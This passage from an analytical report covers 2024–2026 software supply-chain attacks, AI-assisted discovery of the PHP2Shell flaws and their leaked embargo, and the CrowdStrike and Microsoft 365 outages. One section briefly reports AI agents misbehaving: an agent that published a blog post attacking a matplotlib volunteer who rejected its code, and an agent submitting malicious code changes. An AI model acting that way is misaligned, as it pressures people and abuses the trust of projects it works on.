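*Beneath the Mask* (2025) found no earlier attempt to look automatically for Jia Tan's kind of behaviour in other projects, so the lack of a second known case was weak evidence that none existed. Less ambitious attacks can last for years. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, described eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. The packages had 40,000 downloads between them and far fewer users than xz, so there were fewer people who might notice something odd. It's reasonable to think that some undiscovered backdoors exist, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many or how important they are.

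### Stolen accounts in 2025 and 2026

In most of the later attacks in the public record, the attackers took over a real maintainer's account or computer, which required much less patience than becoming a maintainer.

One target was axios, a JavaScript package. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account. About two weeks before the attack, people posing as a company's founder and staff invited him to a convincing online workspace. They arranged a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he thought was the needed software, and it gave the attackers control of the machine.

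On 31 March 2026 they used his access to publish two malicious versions of axios. Outsiders noticed about 40 minutes after the first appeared, but the attackers deleted their warnings from the project's page. Datadog Security Labs explains that a second maintainer tried to shut the attackers out but couldn't, because the stolen account had higher permissions than his own. He contacted npm, which removed both versions just under three hours after the first appeared. As with xz, having a second maintainer did not by itself protect the project.

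Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that axios has more than 100 million downloads a week and that Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. At that rate, people and automated systems would download axios about 1.8 million times in three hours. Many would have requested an older version, so the number of infected computers was probably much lower. Anyone who routinely waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided the attack.

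Other attackers automated the theft of accounts. In September and November 2025, worms called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing programmers' passwords and access keys and using them to infect more packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a successor that began with one maintainer's account on 4 August 2026. It reached more than 430 packages, including some from the delivery company Deliveroo and the software firm Qlik. The attackers published the malicious versions through the projects' own release systems, so these versions carried valid certificates of origin, which could make a malicious release look more trustworthy.

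The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the affected packages' normal monthly total, including clean versions, so they show how far the worm could have reached. The harm depends on which keys the worm stole and how the thieves used them before the owners replaced them. It is harder to see than an outage and may come months later, through an account that seems unrelated to npm.

The attacks continued through the autumn. In October, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had used stolen access keys to publish malicious copies of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. A month later, *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) described attackers who abused a project's release process to steal the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. *North Korea-Linked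 PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered the broadest campaign by number of projects. GitHub hosts the code of most open-source projects, but a repository there may have millions of users or none, so compromising 7,600 of them could matter less than compromising a single package like axios.

### What AI changes

Jia Tan's first contribution came a year before the release of ChatGPT, so limits on AI models would not have prevented the attack on xz. The argument for limits is that AI could make such attacks take less work and let one group run many at once.

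There is incomplete evidence of this for impersonation. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attackers were using AI to be more productive at researching their targets and at deception. In *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, Inman and Hernandez (2026) investigated an earlier attack by the group that Google later blamed for the axios attack. The victim reported seeing what looked like an AI-generated video of a company's chief executive, but the investigators couldn't recover evidence to confirm it. The axios maintainer said that the attackers had copied a founder's likeness, but he didn't say how.

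No publicly known case, however, shows AI keeping up a false identity for years, as Jia Tan did. The nearest example is an AI agent that contributed to open-source projects under the name Kai Gritun. According to an article reposted on longform.social, its contributions were harmless and passed human review. The security company Socket warned that agents could use the same approach to build trust quickly. Willison (2026) and Mossdorf, in *WTF*, both reported another case, in which a volunteer for the charting library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's contribution and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The attack resembles the pressure put on Collin, but the volunteer didn't give in, and there's no sign that anyone was trying to take over the project.

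Built-in refusals would probably do little against a patient impostor. Most of Jia Tan's work was useful, so a model would have had no reason to refuse to write it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about phishing emails. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do more, because it may recognise an attacker from a pattern of use. Inman and Hernandez mention that UNC1069 uses Google's model Gemini, which suggests that Google can see some of this activity. No one else can see how an attacker uses an open-weight model on their own computer.

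AI may also help attackers indirectly by tiring out maintainers. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarises six authors who say that AI has made code easy to write and submit, but a person still has to judge every contribution. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, describes volunteers exhausted by poor AI-written submissions, among which they must also find the real security fixes. These are informed accounts rather than measurements, and Zorz notes that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect. They still bear directly on xz, because an overloaded maintainer has more reason to welcome a capable stranger. Paying maintainers would address that weakness whether or not the stranger used AI.

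Defenders can use the same technology for review. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper's *When an AI agent came knocking* reports that the software company Datadog screens almost 10,000 proposed code changes a week and caught malicious ones from an AI agent. This is the company's own account, and catching some attacks doesn't tell us how many got through. Datadog screens changes from its own staff as well as from outsiders, which matters because Jia Tan was an insider by the time of the attack. But screening only flags suspicious changes, and someone trustworthy still has to investigate them. Datadog employs people who can do that, whereas xz in early 2024 had only Collin and the attacker, Jia Tan.

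## When AI found the exploit before the fix was ready: PHP in 2026

The PHP emergency began with a security audit. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, paid for the audit, PHP's first by outsiders in years. According to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*, the auditors reported 27 problems, 17 of them security-related, after checking only the most critical parts of the code. While fixing one of these, a developer noticed another flaw. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave damaged data behind and later treat it as valid.

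### Two years without a repair

On the day of the patches, the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, published an account of what had followed. Because there was no known way to attack through the damaged data, the security team prioritized flaws with obvious effects. The team also worked out several possible repairs, but some would have broken existing programs, some could have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and some required changes to many extensions, which are add-ons that outsiders write and maintain. Nearly every request uses the affected code, so a bad repair might have hurt more websites than a flaw that nobody knew how to exploit.

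The team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly. Few developers knew this part of PHP well enough to help, and they had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources. Greig (2026) wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials took no action, which is a little unfair because they worked on the flaw but couldn't settle on a repair.

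By the summer of 2026 the team also had far more security reports to read, because AI had made them easy to write. Between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports as duplicates, harmless or impossible to reproduce. It handled about eight reports a week and closed seven for each vulnerability published, but Daubois says there was still a backlog. Ruling out a bad report can take as long as confirming a real flaw. The team used AI to check reports and to group those with the same cause, but a person made every decision and wrote or reviewed every patch.

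By then the Foundation was expanding its security work. It set up a second security team in May, hired Daubois in July to handle reports, and hired another developer in September for hardening work. But more staff alone would not have settled the disagreement over which of several unattractive repairs to choose, and the security team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

### From a suspicion to a working attack

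The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to run code on PHP servers through the problem first seen in 2024. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. Also on 11 August, OpenAI reported the same underlying problem. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

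PHP's developers had put the two-year-old bug aside for more urgent problems. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* therefore exaggerates the contrast when it describes the bug as having "stumped human developers" until AI-assisted researchers built exploits in two weeks. We don't know what a skilled team could have done with two uninterrupted weeks.

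The people who built the exploits are a better source. In *PHP2Shell*, the Wiz report that gave the flaws their nickname, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) say the attack required a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could practically manage. With AI models, they adapted it to several popular web programs in hours. Wiz sells security services and shares the credit for the discovery, so it has a reason to make the work sound hard. But three teams using AI reached similar results within two weeks of one another, after two years without a reported attack. The audit and the extra attention may explain part of this, and the models probably explain much of the rest.

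A capable model still required people who knew where to direct it. The PHP project had scanned its code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the Foundation says the full danger became clear only with the August reports.

### How the secret came out

The repair was the Foundation's top security priority from 11 August, and its staff eventually worked weekends on it. Tzadik and colleagues thank Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and several others for helping to prepare protections for customers who couldn't patch at once. Everyone involved was to keep the flaws secret until Thursday 22 October, and apparently they did so for ten weeks.

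The table combines the Foundation's account with Amazon's, reproduced in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), and Cloudflare's, reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone on an anonymous connection makes an apparent attempt on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers begin to circulate online |
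| 21 October, early | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes copies of PHP containing the repair |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon records more attempts, apparently by several attackers |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare begins filtering attack traffic for its customers |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| 22 October | The original release date |

Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. The user who posted it cited a "reliable source" for the planned announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user didn't know about the embargo. The post gave no method of attack, but it revealed that PHP's core had a very serious flaw.

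Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation says they helped others develop exploits faster. None of the attempts that the Foundation examined that evening worked. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day and says it couldn't release it sooner because the fix was still being packaged.

The Foundation accuses Chainguard of deliberately breaking the agreement. Like other distributors, the company had received the patch early so that its customers could install it as soon as the flaws became public. It published its copies first, which let attackers study the patch while most PHP users were still waiting for it. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) also covers the dispute. Chainguard didn't answer Greig's request for comment.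 It may have thought its customers' safety came first because the flaws were already leaking, but publishing early left everyone else worse off.

### Whether AI found the flaws before attackers did

OpenAI said that it did, and *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported this on the day of the patches. Amazon's record of the attempt on 17 October doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, because Calif and OpenAI had reported the attack 67 days earlier. The record does show that somebody outside the group probably knew how to attempt the attack while it was still secret, though Amazon couldn't establish how they had learned it.

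We can't tell from the public evidence whether the information leaked from the group or the attacker found the flaw independently, perhaps with a model. A leak would be a lesson about keeping secrets. But if the attacker found the flaw independently, the defenders' lead was about two months at most, and taking ten weeks to prepare a patch was riskier than it seemed. An attacker could also have used the flaw for years without anyone noticing, so "before attackers" means before any attack that defenders know about.

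### Which theory explains the failed disclosure

In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) called the process a model of cooperation that broke down when it mattered most. Perrow's idea of tight coupling explains why a few slips did so much damage. All the participants depended on one secret, so a mistake by any of them exposed every PHP user, including people who had never heard of the arrangement.

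The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of participants. Suppose each organisation has a 5 percent chance of accidentally leaking something, independently of the others. With three organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. With fifteen, a realistic number for the PHP group, it is about 54 percent. But each addition also brought some protection, since Cloudflare could filter attacks eleven hours before the patches only because it knew about the flaws in advance. Perrow would have recognised the problem that sharing the flaws early, a safety measure, also created a new way to fail.

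But interactive complexity, the other half of his theory, was mostly missing. The operators at Three Mile Island couldn't tell what was happening to their reactor, whereas in October everyone understood almost immediately that the secret was out and what to do about it. The interaction was also foreseeable, because people have known for decades that secrets leak.

High-reliability theory explains the failure better, because ordinary discipline could have prevented each mistake or limited its effects. Whoever told the forum user could have kept quiet or explained the restrictions. Calif could have required a second person to approve the video. Once it had a working fix, the PHP project could have had a release ready to publish at an hour's notice. OpenAI drew a similar lesson. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI based on the PHP case, under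 which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

The stalled repair also has an organisational explanation, which fits Kroll and colleagues' argument that people usually know about a hazard and fail to act. But the argument that the danger looks obvious only in hindsight is stronger here than at Davis-Besse. The engineers there had a valve that had already failed and a simple remedy, while PHP's developers had a theoretical danger and several possible repairs, all risky because a change to PHP's core could break extensions all over the world. The complexity Perrow describes therefore slowed the repair, even if it didn't cause the leak.

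### Sites offline and servers exposed

An EU agency warned that websites might have to go offline while PHP prepared its patches, according to a Reuters report that Krebs cites. The advice made sense because the only protection was to patch or upgrade, as a PHP core developer quoted by Tsai said. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Log4j's users had faced much the same questions in 2021.

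The published counts seem to conflict partly because people counted different things. Krebs wrote that nearly 70 percent of websites needed an update. Greig cites an analysis by the malware-checking service VirusTotal that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. Both figures can be right, since one address can serve thousands of websites. Both are far larger than the dozens or hundreds of sites that went offline.

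Estimates of how many servers could never receive the patch differ more. VirusTotal found at least 758,000 addresses reporting a version that PHP no longer supports, or 15 percent of its total. Many servers don't report their version, so the true share is probably well above that. The security group Cisco Talos thought about half of vulnerable systems might go without a patch, and the Censys figures imply 58 percent. VirusTotal also found only 85,000 addresses reporting the latest versions available before the emergency, which suggests few owners were keeping up even with routine updates.

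### Attacks that worked

On 21 October, Krebs reported that, according to experts, attackers were already using the flaws. Five days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found plenty of attempts but very little proof of success. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that an attack on a European government agency involved PHP, because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

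The first solid proof that the exploit was real came from decoy servers that a security engineer at the AI company Perplexity had set up to be easy to attack. He recorded 35 successful attacks, though these did not show that the exploit would work on an ordinary website. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 28 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and had given federal agencies until the next day to patch. The monitoring company GreyNoise counted at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

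The most serious report, the security company Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), describes an apparently Chinese campaign that combined the PHP flaws with a second vulnerability to take full control of 25 servers in four countries. The attacker then concentrated on three servers belonging to a US government-affiliated organisation and gained lasting access to the system that manages its users' accounts. If Dream is right, this was worse than most of the shutdowns put together, because an intruder who can read an organisation's passwords may stay for months, while a website that closes for an afternoon loses some visitors. Dream relies on files it recovered and has not named the maker of the affected equipment, so outsiders will find the details hard to check.

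Several things probably kept the numbers down. Large hosting companies patched quickly, and one of them, DreamHost, updated its whole network by the next day. Filters and shutdowns blocked some attacks. The exploit was also unreliable on busy servers, where other visitors' requests disturbed the conditions it needed. *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Wiz, reported that Wiz had seen no successful attack among the attempts it captured and, as of 27 October, knew of no public exploit that worked against any target.

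An early estimate that most attackers could build an exploit with AI's help in under an hour was therefore badly wrong for this flaw, at least for exploits that work in practice. Advocates of restriction can fairly cite this as evidence that skill still mattered. The outlook was less reassuring, though. SC Media UK reports that by that same week, the security firm Trail of Bits had privately built an exploit that its chief executive called "production-grade" and said worked on ordinary server settings.

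### Repairs after the repair

By 27 October the number of exposed, vulnerable machines that Wiz could see had fallen by about 67 percent in a few days, but the number of organisations with at least one such machine had fallen by only 48 percent. Many organisations seem to have repaired most of their servers and missed a few, and an attacker may need only one. Shriki and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from patching and how much from switching machines off or disconnecting them. Wiz's customers pay someone to watch their servers, so unmonitored websites elsewhere have probably fared worse.

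Old PHP versions make up a smaller share of the servers in Wiz's data than in the internet-wide counts. Of the exposed and vulnerable machines in Wiz's data, 5.7 percent ran PHP 7.3 or earlier, down from 8.3 percent five days before. Wiz describes these as the versions with no official backport (a patch adapted to older software). This suggests that some other unsupported versions received backports after the first day, so the early estimates of permanently exposed servers may have been too high.

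On 26 October Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported another flaw that would not get an emergency patch. In November PHP patched seven critical vulnerabilities and had to correct part of its October repair. Tzadik and colleagues' October claim that the patch fixed the problem at its core and eliminated every variant now looks overconfident. Wiz's October figures also don't show how many servers are fully protected today, because everyone who patched in October needed to patch again.

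### What would have changed the outcome

If the team had chosen a repair in 2024 and someone had funded the work, the known cause of the first October flaw would have been gone before Calif's audit. A thorough repair might also have removed the second flaw, which was closely related, though a narrow one might not have. Owners would have had two years to receive the patch through routine updates, including those running versions that PHP still supported in 2024 but has since dropped.

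This would almost certainly have made the emergency smaller. The Foundation put several people on the problem full time in August 2026, and they produced the patches in ten weeks. The work might have taken longer in 2024, without a working attack to test against, but it was clearly possible. Whether it would have prevented the emergency entirely is less certain. Servers that never update would still have been vulnerable, and a model could have compared the old code with the new to attack them. The November flaws also show that researchers had more to find. And the wrong choice could have broken websites, as the team feared. Money would have helped only if somebody also had the authority to decide.

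If nobody had had access to a capable model, the flaw would have stayed in PHP, and the team would probably have continued to treat it as theoretical. A worldwide emergency in October 2026 would have been very unlikely, because nobody had reported an attack based on the flaw in two years, and the researchers who eventually did said they relied on AI. The team would also have had fewer reports to sort through, which might have left time for the repair.

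We can be much less confident about the years after that. People can still carry out an attack at the edge of human ability, and a government with patient experts might have found the flaw and kept it secret. A world without the models would have been safer in October, but some organisations might have remained exposed to an attack that no one was looking for. That short-term safety is the strongest support the PHP case gives to the capability claim, but it depends on nobody having the models, and once they exist, the realistic choice is who may use them.

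If a capable model had been available only to vetted defenders, the discovery would have gone much the same way, because that is close to what happened. Krazit says that Patch the Planet gave projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts, and the PHP team had used other restricted tools. Limiting access to a model also doesn't stop people from leaking its findings. The known slips came from a forum user with a source, a vetted security firm and a supplier that had received the patch in confidence, so the leak would have gone much the same way too.

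The difference would have come afterwards, when attackers raced to build an exploit from the leak and the patch. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* argues that defenders with the best models have a head start over attackers who rely on open-weight ones, and that they must use it while it lasts. Wiz's count of exposed machines fell by two-thirds in days, so even a few extra weeks would have protected many servers, though they would have done little for those that nobody was going to repair.

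It is hard to say how many break-ins restriction would have prevented, because few were confirmed. Dream found that the intruders' systems held a publicly available AI programming tool and an AI attack platform. That suggests AI helped them, but a group able to adapt the exploit to particular firewalls may have managed without it. Restriction would probably have reduced the number of less skilled attackers more than it hindered this group, and most of those attackers were failing anyway.

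## Why fast, automatic updates also spread failures

In October 2026 the owners of PHP servers had to install a patch before attackers had a reliable exploit. The surest way to do this is to let software update itself, because nobody has to hear about the flaw, find the affected machines and make time to patch them. But the same system can also deliver a faulty update to millions of machines within an hour. In Perrow's terms, automatic and simultaneous updating is tight coupling, since it removes the delay in which somebody might notice a mistake. In July 2024, without any attack, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

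### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything and an intruder can't easily switch it off. A failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas a failure in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to volunteers and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files that the sensor used to recognise new kinds of attack. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, testified in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) that CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these files a day, to all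 customers in one session. The company hadn't thought they needed a staged release because they held settings, not code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in a February 2024 version of the sensor. The definition of a new feature listed 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every file accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July the company sent a file that required a specific 21st value. The sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

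Three checks could have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but only with files that accepted anything in the last field. A validation program examined each file before release, but it was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 items. The sensor had no check against reading past the end of its list. The company describes a "confluence" of flaws, which makes the crash sound unluckier than it was, because the validation program contained the same mistake it was supposed to catch, much as the backup seal on Challenger's booster had the same weakness as the main one.

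CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Only Windows machines that were online in that period and ran a recent version of the sensor received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

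### What failed, and why repair was slow

Microsoft said such a small percentage had a large effect because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) lists airlines, banks, shops and emergency services among those affected. Delta Air Lines alone reportedly cancelled more than 5,500 flights. In Britain, live train departure boards failed during the morning rush hour and some broadcasters couldn't provide live coverage, according to *2024 Statement on CrowdStrike* (Reeves, 2024). One insurance firm estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

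The best measurements come from hospitals, because a research group was already scanning their networks for ransomware attacks. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of nearly 1,100 services that stopped responding, they judged that 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Of the outages they timed, 58 percent ended within six hours and about 8 percent lasted more than two days. They measured from outside the hospitals, so they couldn't tell how often staff worked around the problem or whether any patient was harmed.

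Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Some users got a machine working by restarting it repeatedly, but technicians had to repair many computers in person. A member of Congress from Mississippi told Meyers that in rural areas it could take days to get the right person there. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July and reported on 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online.

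The outage clearly meets Perrow's condition of tight coupling. Interactive complexity is harder to find. Several faults had to coincide, but they did so in one short sequence, and CrowdStrike understood enough to withdraw the file in little over an hour. Releasing updates gradually was also a well-known remedy. CrowdStrike already released its code in stages, and the senior Democrat at the hearing pointed out that Symantec, another security company, had begun releasing updates gradually after a faulty one crashed its customers' computers in 2007. A safety device did cause the accident, as Perrow could rightly add, but this ordinary precaution would have kept it small.

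The failure involved neither an attacker nor an AI model. When the committee's chairman asked whether AI had decided to launch the update, Meyers said it hadn't. Restricting AI models would therefore not have prevented the failure.

An attacker could still use the same kind of channel. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, compares the outage with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got into several federal networks through the agencies' network management software. Staged release does less against such an attack because, while a faulty update crashes machines, an update meant for spying is supposed to leave them running, and the first recipients may notice nothing.

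### Sending an update to one percent first

If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to one percent of those 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. An hour of monitoring would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, since the crashes began almost at once. If the update is a security patch, though, the machines still waiting for it remain vulnerable. The table assumes that any fault appears during the monitoring period, and counts one unpatched machine for one day as a machine-day.

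| How the update goes out | Machines that crash if it is faulty | Extra exposure if it is a patch |
|---|---|---|
| To all 8.5 million at once | 8.5 million | None |
| To 1%, then the rest after an hour | 85,000 | 0.35 million machine-days |
| To 1%, then the rest after a week | 85,000 | 59 million machine-days |

Watching an update for an hour before releasing it widely prevents 99 percent of the crashes and gives attackers almost no extra time. Watching it for a week leaves systems exposed to attack for 168 times as long, which is worthwhile only if the fault is slow to appear. Some faults are slow to appear, but few organisations can know in advance which ones.

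CrowdStrike says its processes had worked for a decade without such an incident, which helps explain why it had skipped even the hour. If it had released 11 files a day throughout, this would be one disaster in about 40,000 releases, or an average of roughly 200 crashed machines per release. Spread out evenly, those crashes would have been a minor nuisance for a company of its size. But they all happened on the same morning, when airlines and hospitals could not borrow working computers from one another.

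CrowdStrike now releases these files in rings, starting with its own machines. Customers choose whether to receive them early, with the general release, later or not at all. Meyers suggested early delivery for test machines and a longer wait for the most critical systems, but warned that customers who wait won't have the latest information about threats. The system also works only if enough customers with similar machines volunteer for the early ring. If every hospital waits, a file that crashes hospital computers may not be caught before the general release.

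### How soon attackers strike

How long users can safely wait to install a patch depends on how quickly attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. Google's security researchers measure the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch was released. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* concludes that this now happens routinely.

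The trend is worrying, but the average is less useful than it seems for deciding how fast to patch. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws three days after each patch comes out, and a tenth 97 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, yet anyone who installs patches within two days avoids attacks on nine of the ten flaws. During the 97 days before the tenth patch, only defences that don't depend on knowing the flaw could help.

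Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security company Rapid7 shows that the median time before a new vulnerability entered the US government's list of known exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. Part of that drop could come from officials updating the list faster. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, most exploitation began within a week, which is as long as a cautious organisation might spend watching its first wave of updates.

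But attackers never use most flaws. Rapid7 found confirmed exploitation of only 0.8 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, though that was at least eight times the rate in 2022. Waiting a week to install an average patch is therefore a small risk, but it is a large one for flaws like the PHP ones, which attackers were trying to use before the patch existed. This argues for watching patches for dangerous flaws for hours and the rest for days, although it is difficult to tell on the first day which flaws are dangerous.

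InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. If so, keeping the details secret delays attackers less than it used to, and projects have to write and release patches faster. The exploits that Mythos Preview built from Firefox's published fixes support this. PHP is a weaker example, because reliable exploits were slow to appear even after the patch was public.

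AI can't explain most of the change so far, because Google's average had already fallen below zero in 2024, well before the models of 2026. But if models shorten the time further, they will push defenders towards installing updates sooner and with less testing. This connects the capability claim to the infrastructure claim, since attackers using a more capable model can make an accident more likely even at a company they never attack.

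### How long organisations take to patch

Organisations patch much more slowly than attackers act. CyberScoop reports that in Verizon's annual data breach study, which covered more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose to 43 days from 32 the year before. Organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on the government's list of those under attack, down from 38 percent. Since most of the listed flaws were not fully repaired, the 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs and understates the typical wait.

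*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a study by the credit-rating company Moody's, which found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch. That is twice Verizon's figure. The two companies looked at different organisations and may have defined a finished repair differently, so the gap doesn't show that patching slowed during 2026. Both figures are many times the five days in Rapid7's data. CPO Magazine notes that Verizon's data ends in October 2025, so it doesn't reflect the many flaws that AI models helped people find in 2026, though it does cover a year in which organisations had 50 percent more critical flaws to patch.

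The US government has responded by cutting the deadline for installing patches to three days, under a new rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA. Rosanes (2026), who reported on the rule in June in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, suggested that insurers might adopt the same standard for their customers, although it doesn't bind them. Three days is enough time to try a patch on some machines for a few hours, or even a day, but not to watch it for a week.

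A deadline also doesn't address the main reason people give for postponing fixes. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, in which the most common reason was the risk of breaking something (28 percent), followed by lack of time (22 percent). These reasons are self-reported, and the article's author runs one of the companies that sponsored the survey. Still, the answer is believable after the faulty update of July 2024. Each faulty update gives people a reason to delay the next good one, so testing updates properly may speed up patching as much as any deadline.

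The same survey found that 60 percent of organisations and projects thought AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code. Each package brings its own updates. In November 2026 Microsoft's regular update addressed 1,252 vulnerabilities, according to the Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026). A hospital can't study that many changes one by one, so it has to trust Microsoft's testing or try the update on a few machines first.

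### A failure that staging missed

The Washington Spectator argues that people rushing to repair interdependent systems now cause some of the failures. Its main example is the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that the outage lasted nearly 24 hours and left most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, unable to reach their mailboxes. Customers in at least 74 countries and territories lost service. Microsoft ruled out an attack.

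The trouble began in the gateway servers that route users' requests. A defect made them stop responding under heavy load. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says three conditions exposed it: planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the meeting and chat service Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American usage was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

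As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which then stopped too. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) reports the extent of the failure. Suppose ten servers each run at 70 percent of capacity. If two are offline for maintenance, the other eight must run at 87.5 percent, which is normally safe. But if a defect makes servers fail at 85 percent, all eight are in danger, and each failure adds to the load on the rest. Moving traffic away from a failed server is a standard safety measure that would have helped with almost any other fault.

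Microsoft's outage fits Perrow's theory better than CrowdStrike's does because it meets both of his conditions, complexity and coupling. Ordinary conditions combined with a hidden fault in a way the operators hadn't foreseen, and automatic rerouting spread the failure before they could stop it. However, Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that the company had encountered the bug before. If its engineers had understood the danger and could have removed it, critics like Kroll and colleagues would have a good case that the organisation failed to act on a warning.

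Haste probably wasn't the problem, which weakens the Washington Spectator's use of the example. The change to the gateways had begun rolling out more than three months earlier without visible trouble, and no reasonable monitoring period would have caught the fault. CrowdStrike's mismatch also went unnoticed for almost five months in code that the company had released in stages. Staging finds faults that appear under the conditions of the first wave, but a fault triggered only by a particular file or unusually heavy traffic can pass through every stage. Testing under extreme load helps more against such faults, as does letting overloaded servers turn some users away instead of passing everyone on to the next server.

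### Whether a variety of software would help

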